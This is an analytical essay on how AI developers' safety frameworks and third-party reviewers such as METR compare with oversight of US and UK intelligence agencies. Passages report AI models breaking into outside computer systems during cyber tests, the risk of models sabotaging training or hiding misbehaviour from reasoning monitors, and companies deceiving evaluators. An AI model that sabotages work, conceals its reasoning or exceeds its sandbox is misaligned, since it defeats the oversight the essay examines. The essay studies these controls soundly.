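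The most important words in an AI developer's safety framework are usually in its capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) each have a threshold for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one, called "Critical", for models that could attack well-defended computer systems by themselves.

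| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models could replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in pace because of automation | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | A model can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost |
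| Can outsiders measure it? | Partly: it contains numbers, but they depend on internal data | Partly: experts can test a released model, but "many" and "hardened" have no fixed meaning | Hardly: it depends on how Google's own teams work |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
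| Evidence | A written argument, with no fixed list of tests | Automated tests, expert studies if needed, then "holistic judgment" | Early-warning tests with alert levels, then internal review |
| Published changes | Every version, with a log of changes and reasons | New versions, with a list of key changes | New versions, with a short explanation |

In all three cases the company decides whether its own model has reached a threshold, and none of the frameworks commits in advance to a public test score that would decide it. Anthropic's original policy did specify some of its tests. The company dropped that approach in October 2024 because, it said, tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or flag a model as dangerous too early. That is reasonable, since a benchmark from 2024 would be nearly useless now. But outsiders are left to judge the company's argument after the fact, when they might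 have been able to check a test score.

Anthropic's definition of doubled progress, two years' worth of progress in one, is the most exact part of any of these thresholds. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms. The combined gain is 3 × 3, or 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81 times, so a company has doubled its pace only if it gains about 81 times in a single year. A gain of 18 times, twice the normal 9, amounts to only about 1.3 years of normal progress. OpenAI has a different threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way for a model to reach it is to bring about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

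The number still needed interpreting. In July 2026 Anthropic addressed a case that people had raised in discussion, in which AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic said this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating.

This reading is easier to check than the alternative. Outsiders can at least estimate how fast models are improving, but nobody can observe how fast they would have improved without AI. It is also narrower, so one of Anthropic's promises may take effect later. Anthropic promises an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model past this threshold. Critics can object to this because Anthropic printed the new reading in its change log, a chance that nobody outside the government had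 with "relevant" in 2006.

Thresholds can also become harder to apply as models approach them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that its safeguards would not depend entirely on that judgement.

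To check whether Anthropic or OpenAI kept its commitments, a reader also has to work out which document's commitments were binding. Anthropic deals with the legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, and said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

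### What happened when a model reached OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold had a real test in August 2026. If a model reached that level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not specify any such safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level.

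OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development", as the framework required, although the framework used the word "halt".

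Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was much other work on Astra, but some training and testing of the model met the new requirements. The company also announced it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI's models were already approaching or reaching the old framework's critical thresholds.

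OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later. At the end of the month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

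OpenAI may have followed its rule. The duty to halt could have begun only when the company formally decided that Astra was Critical, and by then it had new safeguards. Writing the new standard down internally could have counted as specifying it, or "further development" could have covered only work that failed the new security checks. Each reading is defensible, but someone who read the framework in 2025 would more likely have expected training to stop completely until OpenAI published a standard. The company did not explain its reading of the clause in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September.

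The threshold was also open to interpretation, though here OpenAI seems to have erred on the side of caution. A Critical model had to be able to exploit flaws in "many" hardened systems. The expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. Astra escaped the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the computer, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user account into one with full control. Astra also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, and it used two previously unknown flaws during an internal test built from 20 recent ones. Either OpenAI had more evidence than it described, or it read "many" loosely. A company could read the word just as loosely to justify launching a product.

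OpenAI was far more open about Astra than the NSA was about phone records. It announced the problem within a day of reaching its conclusion and gave dates for the main decisions. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had anticipated part of the difficulty. It complained that the 2025 framework's sections on safeguards generally didn't state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient.

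### When a developer changes its commitments

Developers have good reasons to amend their frameworks, because the technology changes faster than they can plan for. But a company about to break a rule can also avoid the breach by changing the rule.

Anthropic made the largest such change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were already in place. The 2026 version replaced this rule with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second is more demanding and contains what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, but the company doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't.

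Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, cautiously welcomed the change. GovAI judged that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow, but thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted. The reaction of other companies is a serious worry because, by GovAI's count, 11 of them have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023.

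The most important promise in the new policy is also harder to check. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model under certain conditions, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but outsiders cannot see what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Anthropic concedes in the policy that in many cases it "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies". The old promise was easier to check, but if Anthropic was right about the competition, it was also less likely to last. In exchange, Anthropic made more promises about procedure. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and record each change to the policy.

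A smaller amendment looks worse because of its timing. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. The company called the revision minor and argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the dangers the standard addressed came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards. Eight days later it put the standard into force for the first time. The argument may well be correct, but Anthropic should expect people to ask whether it could have met the original standard.

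In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion as a risk category from its framework. The first version had included models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that ran against their own interests. The company dropped the category because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It planned to handle the risk through its usage policies and other work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Mowshowitz accepted that many aspects of the problem need a response from society as a whole, but did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook".

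### A test for a checkable rule

These cases suggest four questions to ask of any clause in a published rulebook:

1. Would two people who saw the same facts usually agree on whether the rule applied?
2. Is it clear who decides?
3. Does that person have to leave a record that an inspector could read?
4. Does the organisation have to publish any interpretation that changes the result, before relying on it?

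The FBI's rule about searching for elected officials does well. People rarely disagree about whether somebody holds elected office. The deputy director decides whether to approve a search, and the bureau must keep a record of the approval for reviewers at the Justice Department. The rule is weaker on the fourth question, because the government took about nine months to release the July 2024 text. It also covers people who are "prominent" in a political organisation, and whether someone is prominent is easier to dispute.

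OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development" is hard for outsiders to check. It is clear that the company's leadership decides, and OpenAI promises to document the advice and the decision. But careful readers could disagree about whether the company followed the instruction during the events of August 2026, and the framework doesn't require it to publish its own interpretation.

A better version might be: "Once the Safety Advisory Group cannot rule out Critical capability in a model, we will stop all training of that model until we have published the standard its safeguards must meet and the group has recorded that they meet it." Taken literally, this would also stop training meant to make the model safer. OpenAI could add a written exception for such training, with a duty to report each use. The FBI's procedures have a similar exception for immediate threats to life, and the bureau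 had to record each use and report it to officials who would notify the court.

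## Giving an independent reviewer full access

Clear rules and careful records don't reassure outsiders who can't read the records. Anyone checking whether a particular FBI search met the published standard has to see the search term, the agent's written reasons and the messages the search returned. These are all secret, so an independent reviewer, such as a judge or an inspector, examines them on the public's behalf.

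The public then relies on the reviewer's word as well as the agency's. This helps only if the reviewer is hard to fool and has nothing to gain from a favourable answer.

### Who reviews the intelligence agencies

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | What it may see | Expertise | Can it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court | The Chief Justice picks 11 federal judges, for up to seven years each | What the government files, plus anything the judges order it to produce | Law, with outside advisers in some cases | Yes, after the government removes classified passages |
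| Justice Department inspector general | The president, with the Senate's consent | The department's records, though the Attorney General can block some national security inquiries | Auditing and investigation | Yes, after a check for classified material |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president, with the Senate's consent; at most three of the five members may belong to one party | Records of any federal agency that bear on counterterrorism | Law and policy, with a small staff | Yes, as far as classification allows |
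| Congressional intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | Nearly everything, though the White House can limit notice of the most sensitive covert action to eight members | Politicians with some expert staff | Yes, though they rarely try to release secrets against the president's wishes |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor | Whatever the commissioner needs; officials have a legal duty to supply it | A senior judge, with inspectors and a technical panel | Yes, but the prime minister can cut passages from the annual report |

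Of these reviewers, only the surveillance court and the UK commissioner's office can refuse permission in advance. In Britain a minister signs the most intrusive warrants, and a judge in the commissioner's office must then approve them. The same office later inspects how the agencies used the warrants, so it partly checks its own decisions.

Judges know the law much better than they know computer networks. In 2015 Congress required the surveillance court to keep a panel of at least five outside advisers with security clearances. A judge is supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds a reason not to. The adviser can argue for privacy or explain the technology, which partly meets *Just Security*'s earlier request for an opposing advocate. But most applications are routine, and in those the court still hears only from the government.

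Inspectors general mostly work after the fact. Their great advantage is being able to obtain the original files and question the people who wrote them. Their reviews are slow, and an inspector general who annoys the president can lose the job. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one evening in January 2025.

The oversight board writes mainly for the public, and its 2014 report on Section 702 is probably still the clearest account of how the collection worked. The board cannot give agencies orders, and it has had trouble acting since it lost most of its members in 2025.

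Legislators can change the law and cut an agency's budget, but they make poor inspectors. Just Security describes committees growing too close to the agencies they oversee, partly because siding with secrecy is politically safer than risking blame after an attack. Some members of Congress complained that they could not take notes on secret programmes, consult their own cleared staff or discuss what they had learned with colleagues. The foreword to Born and Wills's *Overseeing Intelligence Services* (2012) says that parliamentarians often lack the time, expertise and independence to do this work alone, and recommends giving much of it to specialist bodies.

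### What reviewers with access missed

From 2008 the surveillance court approved Section 702 collection based on a mistaken understanding of what the NSA was collecting. In part of the programme, the agency took messages from the cables that carry internet traffic. The judges thought it collected only individual messages connected with its targets. On 2 May 2011 the government told them that the NSA was also collecting whole bundles of messages, such as a page of an inbox, when only one message in the bundle was connected with a target.

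Judge John Bates wrote in October 2011 that the collection was "fundamentally different from what the Court had been led to believe". He noted it was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major programme. By then the NSA had checked a sample of 50,440 items by hand. Bates estimated from the results that the agency was collecting up to 56,000 messages a year between people inside the United States, which Section 702 was never meant to reach. He found that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and approved stricter rules in November.

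The judges could have ordered the NSA to explain its equipment at any time, but they apparently had no reason to suspect that the description they had was wrong. The public did not see the opinion until August 2013, when the government released it after the Snowden leaks and a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

In the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, judges also relied at first on what the government told them. Between October 2016 and June 2017, four judges of the surveillance court each approved an FBI application to monitor Page. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved CIA contact and had told the agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers.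 An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source", and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The Justice Department eventually conceded that the last two applications had not justified surveillance.

The errors came to light because the case was a political scandal. Members of Congress and the Attorney General asked for an investigation, and Horowitz's staff spent about 21 months on it, which is more scrutiny than most people under surveillance can expect their cases to receive.

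Horowitz then looked at whether the Page case was unusual. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file with a document supporting each factual claim in an application. The auditors chose 29 applications from eight field offices and asked for the files. In March 2020 they reported that the FBI could not find four of the files and that the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported claims, an average of about 20 each. By September 2021 they had counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedure across the 29 applications. They had also learned that files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications made since 2015.

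These numbers overstate the harm. The Justice Department judged only a handful of the errors material and said none would have undone the court's approval. The auditors also picked the 29 applications by judgement rather than at random, so nobody can extrapolate from them precisely. But the department had been checking a sample of such files for years without raising similar concerns, perhaps partly because it told field offices in advance which applications it would check.

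MI5, Britain's domestic security agency, kept intercepted data on a computer system where it could not properly control who copied the data or make sure staff deleted it on time. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled in January 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019. Senior people at MI5 had known about serious problems for years. The commissioners who oversaw MI5 sent inspectors regularly but did not learn of the problems until MI5 reported them in February 2019.

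Until then the commissioner's office had been approving warrants based partly on MI5's assurances about how it would handle the data. The commissioner at the time, Adrian Fulford, called MI5's handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". The Home Secretary told Parliament about it in fairly vague terms in May 2019, and the details emerged the next month in a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty. The tribunal also criticised the Home Office for failing to make adequate inquiries from December 2016, but it cancelled no warrants and awarded no damages.

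In all three cases the reviewer had a right to the facts but did not know what to ask for. It found out in two of them because the agency eventually confessed, and in the Page case because somebody else went back to the original files. Other such failures may never surface, and nobody can count those that haven't. A reviewer that reads only what the agency has written for it tends to miss whatever the agency has misunderstood or left out. To catch these, it has to choose files for itself, preferably without warning, and employ people who understand the equipment.

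### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No court or commissioner reads an AI developer's files. The nearest equivalent so far is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, the company's periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose.

METR published the earliest of these, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by poisoning the training data of a later model. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its internal teams, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold. METR then spent about two months asking questions.

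Much of what METR received was Anthropic's own account of itself. To make that account more reliable, METR wrote an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions its analysis depended on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. For example, METR asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. It also asked whether training had penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning, which might teach it to misbehave without writing about it.

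METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact people privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose beliefs broadly matched the company's answers. One interview is a very weak check, but the method is good and would work much better with a dozen people.

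Anthropic had initially indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR deserves credit for asking, but it relied on Anthropic to investigate and report an awkward result. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models.

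Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication because of a nondisclosure agreement, but made no changes. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but published three significant and nine minor objections to the argument. An earlier draft had six significant and 17 minor objections, many of which Anthropic had since addressed.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that the public could not, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a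 major incident.

A further review, of the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, was harsher. METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's report "adequately supports its conclusion" that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and its summary of the results counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests and the lack of any public sign of such automation supported it.

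METR's access let it find weak arguments that an outsider would have struggled to find. But in both reviews, METR was confident partly because the model was in public use and nothing terrible had happened, which anyone could see. A reviewer doesn't have that evidence for a model that the company uses only internally, and those are the models for which an independent check matters most.

METR's terms improved in a pilot that also included Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. The companies could redact that information, but they had no right to approve the published result, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and the public might never have known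 that it took part. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls, including which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main conclusions.

The improvement did not carry over to all of METR's work. In September 2026 METR (2026) published a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, based mainly on benchmark scores and questionnaire answers from Anthropic and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the text, although METR signed off on the final version. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted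 any part of it. It did neither, and METR reported that its conclusions had not changed during the company's review. That is somewhat reassuring, but a reviewer who knows that the company can veto a report may soften it in advance.

That October review has the same basic weakness as the surveillance court's approvals in the Page case. In both, the reviewers could judge whether the argument they were given was coherent, but not whether the files supported it.

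Preparing files for a reviewer can itself expose problems that a developer has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, Anthropic staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

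### Reviewers inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company laptops and desks. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

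Anthropic gave up its veto over what this team publishes. It can still require METR to remove information in certain categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not silence the evaluators, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that it could still demand redactions. Both are right. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, Anthropic had used this power to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

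Anthropic also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It said that evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's business, but under a partnership announced in December 2025 it helps its own clients adopt Claude, so it would presumably be reluctant to tell them that Claude is dangerous.

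Anthropic and other companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's summary of the pledge is broad enough to cover anything from a two-week test to an evaluator based in the company's office.

There is a good argument for placing the reviewer inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Some of the worst accidents could happen much earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Much of the risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo thinks that a test of the final model could not have caught the problems behind the 2026 Hugging Face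 incident, though it has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to do embedded evaluation itself.

An evaluator who works in the office can informally ask staff about a puzzling remark and read the original records instead of a summary. That would have helped with the misunderstanding of 2011 and the errors in the Page applications. It helps less in a case like MI5's, where people who knew about a problem kept it from the reviewer. Six people cannot look everywhere in a company with thousands of employees, so they depend on somebody telling them where to look. Anthropic should make it easy for an employee to tell them without a manager finding out.

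A reviewer with full access also needs a way to judge what counts as safe. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies do not make standard safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants have long agreed on what those accounts should contain. But there is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so even a careful reviewer who reads everything can offer only an informed opinion.

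### Levels of audit assurance

"Independently audited" can thus mean many things, and a company has an incentive to let readers assume the most impressive one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" to make the differences clear.

At level 1, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. At higher levels, they see more of the organisation and rely less on its word. At level 4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The top two levels need methods that are not yet fully developed.

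METR's review of October 2025 was close to level 1. It had a fixed subject and a limited period, and it depended on the company's answers. The team inside Anthropic has much more access and can compare what different employees say. But nothing in the published terms would stop a company determined to deceive the evaluators. It could hold a sensitive discussion somewhere they cannot see, or run an experiment on computers they do not know about.

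The scale is useful because it shows readers how much they are taking on trust. If Anthropic were honest, the October 2025 review and a level 4 audit might well have reached the same conclusion. They would differ mainly in what they could reveal about a dishonest company, the kind the public most needs protection from.

### Capture

A reviewer can have excellent access and still be too friendly with the people it reviews. Gyges (2026) accuses METR of this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would often have to step aside. METR, which has told the press that it has about 35 employees, also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. RAND got the money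 from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this cannot be proved.

METR accepts no cash from AI companies for its reviews. This removes the most obvious corrupting incentive for commercial auditors, who can lose a client by being too strict. But METR does accept free use of the companies' models for research, and Gyges points out that this is the product they sell. Continued access probably matters more than cash or free use, because an organisation that exists to study advanced AI needs the leading developers to keep letting it in. METR's own account of the four-company pilot shows that this need affected its decisions. A ban on owning equity is plainly right and easy to enforce, but it is likewise limited, since it doesn't address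 friendships or the hope of a future job.

The right to publish is a better protection, because a reviewer who can embarrass the company has some power over it. METR's record also counts against the strongest version of the accusation, that it is thoroughly captured. It published its harsh review of the research automation report months before Anthropic gave up its veto, and it volunteered most of the facts that critics now use against it. The more realistic danger is that METR might give the company the benefit of the doubt a little too often, and nobody outside could tell.

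Gyges's other main objection is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. A bank cannot remove its examiners, but METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. After a serious disagreement, the company could presumably end the arrangement, with some damage to its reputation. That damage might seem minor to a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release.

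A regulator could partly fix this by choosing the reviewer and setting the terms, much as British law gives the Investigatory Powers Commissioner a right to information that MI5 cannot withdraw. The company would then gain little by cultivating a friendly reviewer, and it could not dismiss a hostile one. But reviewers can be too deferential even to companies that did not choose them, as the finance professor David Beim found in 2009 when he studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's bank examiners. A government that appoints the reviewer can also choose a weak one or use the review against a company it dislikes. And few people outside the companies understand these models well enough to inspect them, so a regulator might end up appointing METR.

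Even so, a reviewer with a legal right to stay can press a developer harder than one who is there by invitation. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a modest step in this direction, since a large developer that fell out with its auditor would still need an auditor.

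## Finding and counting violations

Reviewers who read secret files usually tell the public how many decisions they checked and how many broke the rules. The best-documented record of this kind covers the FBI's searches for Americans' messages under Section 702. The published number of searches fell from almost three million in 2021 to a few thousand in 2024, and the reported compliance rate reached nearly 99%. But the FBI had left one kind of search out of its logs, so nobody knows the true figures.

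### How the Justice Department checks the FBI's searches

When an FBI employee searches the collection, the bureau's system should log the search term, the date and who ran the search. If the term identifies an American, it should also log the written reasons for the search. Every week the bureau sends its logs to lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who decide whether the searches followed the rules. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), these lawyers cannot open the FBI's search systems. If they don't understand an entry, they ask the bureau's internal auditors about it or email the person who ran the search.

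A law passed in April 2024 made the Justice Department check every search that the FBI labels as a search for an American. Its lawyers only sample the rest. They typically pick a field office, go through two or three months of its searches and interview some of the people who ran them. They planned to review four of the largest offices every other year and the others every three or four years.

FBI staff can also report their own mistakes, but they rarely do. In the first year under the new law, three field offices reported four improper searches for Americans, while the lawyers found 127.

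Those 127 violations came from 9,089 searches, a compliance rate of 98.6%. The lawyers counted strictly, including 37 cases in which somebody had mistyped a search term. In 13, the search was too broad, nearly always because the person forgot to apply a limit that a lawyer had approved. Another 59 searches had a good enough reason but broke a procedural rule, mostly because nobody had asked a lawyer first. Only 18 lacked the facts to justify them, which is what most people mean by improper spying.

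The typing errors should count as violations, since one wrong digit can bring up a stranger's messages. But if only the 18 unjustified searches counted, the same record would give a compliance rate of 99.8%, so a rate means little unless the agency also publishes a breakdown of violations by type.

The department reports every violation it identifies to the surveillance court and to Congress, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Violations that the lawyers miss go unreported. The inspector general accepted the lawyers' decisions without re-examining individual searches, and the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then took their rate from the inspector general. Several official documents give much the same figure because they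 all rely on a count by one group of lawyers.

### The figures from 2020 to 2025

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | From the summer, searches skip Section 702 data unless staff choose to include it; large batches need a lawyer's approval |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Searches for politicians, journalists and religious figures need approval |
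| 2023 | 57,094 | Staff must write down their reasons before searching; every batch needs approval |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, nearly every search for an American needs approval |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The figures count distinct search terms, so five searches for the same name count once. The government used to count differently and, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, first reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. On a consistent count, searches fell by about half from 2022 to 2023, but comparing the old 2022 figure with the new 2023 one would show a drop of about 70%.

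The high total for 2021 came largely from one investigation. An FBI employee ran huge batches of searches for possible American victims of Russian hackers who were trying to break into critical infrastructure. The number of searches fell in the second half of that year, partly because those batches ended and partly because the default setting changed. Before the change, the FBI's systems searched Section 702 data unless the user opted out, and many staff searched it without realising.

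The later fall of 90%, between 2023 and 2024, is harder to explain, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied it systematically. The new approval rule probably stopped many unnecessary searches. FBI and Justice Department staff also blamed paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline, although nobody who ran searches told the inspector general that they were personally reluctant to search. The oversight board's staff reported that the Justice Department had heard of FBI employees reading through messages by hand to avoid running a search. If that was common, the number of searches fell more than the FBI's reading of Americans' messages did.

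The total rose again in 2025. The Record reported that the FBI gave Congress the new figure in a letter without explaining the increase. Searches for prominent people and organisations in politics, the media and religion rose much faster, from 227 to 839. The FBI suggested operational need and greater familiarity with the rules as likely reasons, but had not formally investigated.

The inspector general asked the FBI to record every request for such a search that its deputy director receives, including those he turns down. The FBI declined because it thought this would take extra resources without protecting anybody's privacy. The inspector general answered that a spreadsheet would be enough. The inspector general seems right, because the deputy director's approval is a formality if he grants every request, and nobody can tell whether he does without a record of refusals.

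### What the court opinions added

The annual totals say nothing about whom the FBI searched for. For that, the public has had to wait for the surveillance court's opinions.

Justice Department lawyers found few problems in the programme's first years, then a growing number from about 2016. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) ruled in October 2018 that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, were inconsistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment because of repeated unjustified searches. The government released the opinion a year later.

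The violations of 2020 and 2021 were worse. FBI staff ran improper searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers concluded that only eight of the donor search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to meet the standard. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, reports more than 278,000 improper searches from 2020 onwards.

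The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2022) examined these failures and the government's response to them in April 2022, and still approved the FBI's procedures. The public learned of the opinion in May 2023, almost three years after the protests.

In an April 2023 opinion, the court saw signs of improvement but noted that the lawyers could examine only a fraction of the FBI's searches, so they might have missed serious violations. The government published the opinion in July.

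These violations were found mainly by outside lawyers, who read logs and interviewed staff. That is a success for the system. But in 2021 the published statistics gave Americans no useful information about whether the FBI was searching for protesters' messages.

### Why a compliance rate misleads by itself

Anybody judging the harm needs to know the number of violations as well as the compliance rate. A 98% compliance rate means 4,000 violations in 200,000 searches, but about 110 in 5,518.

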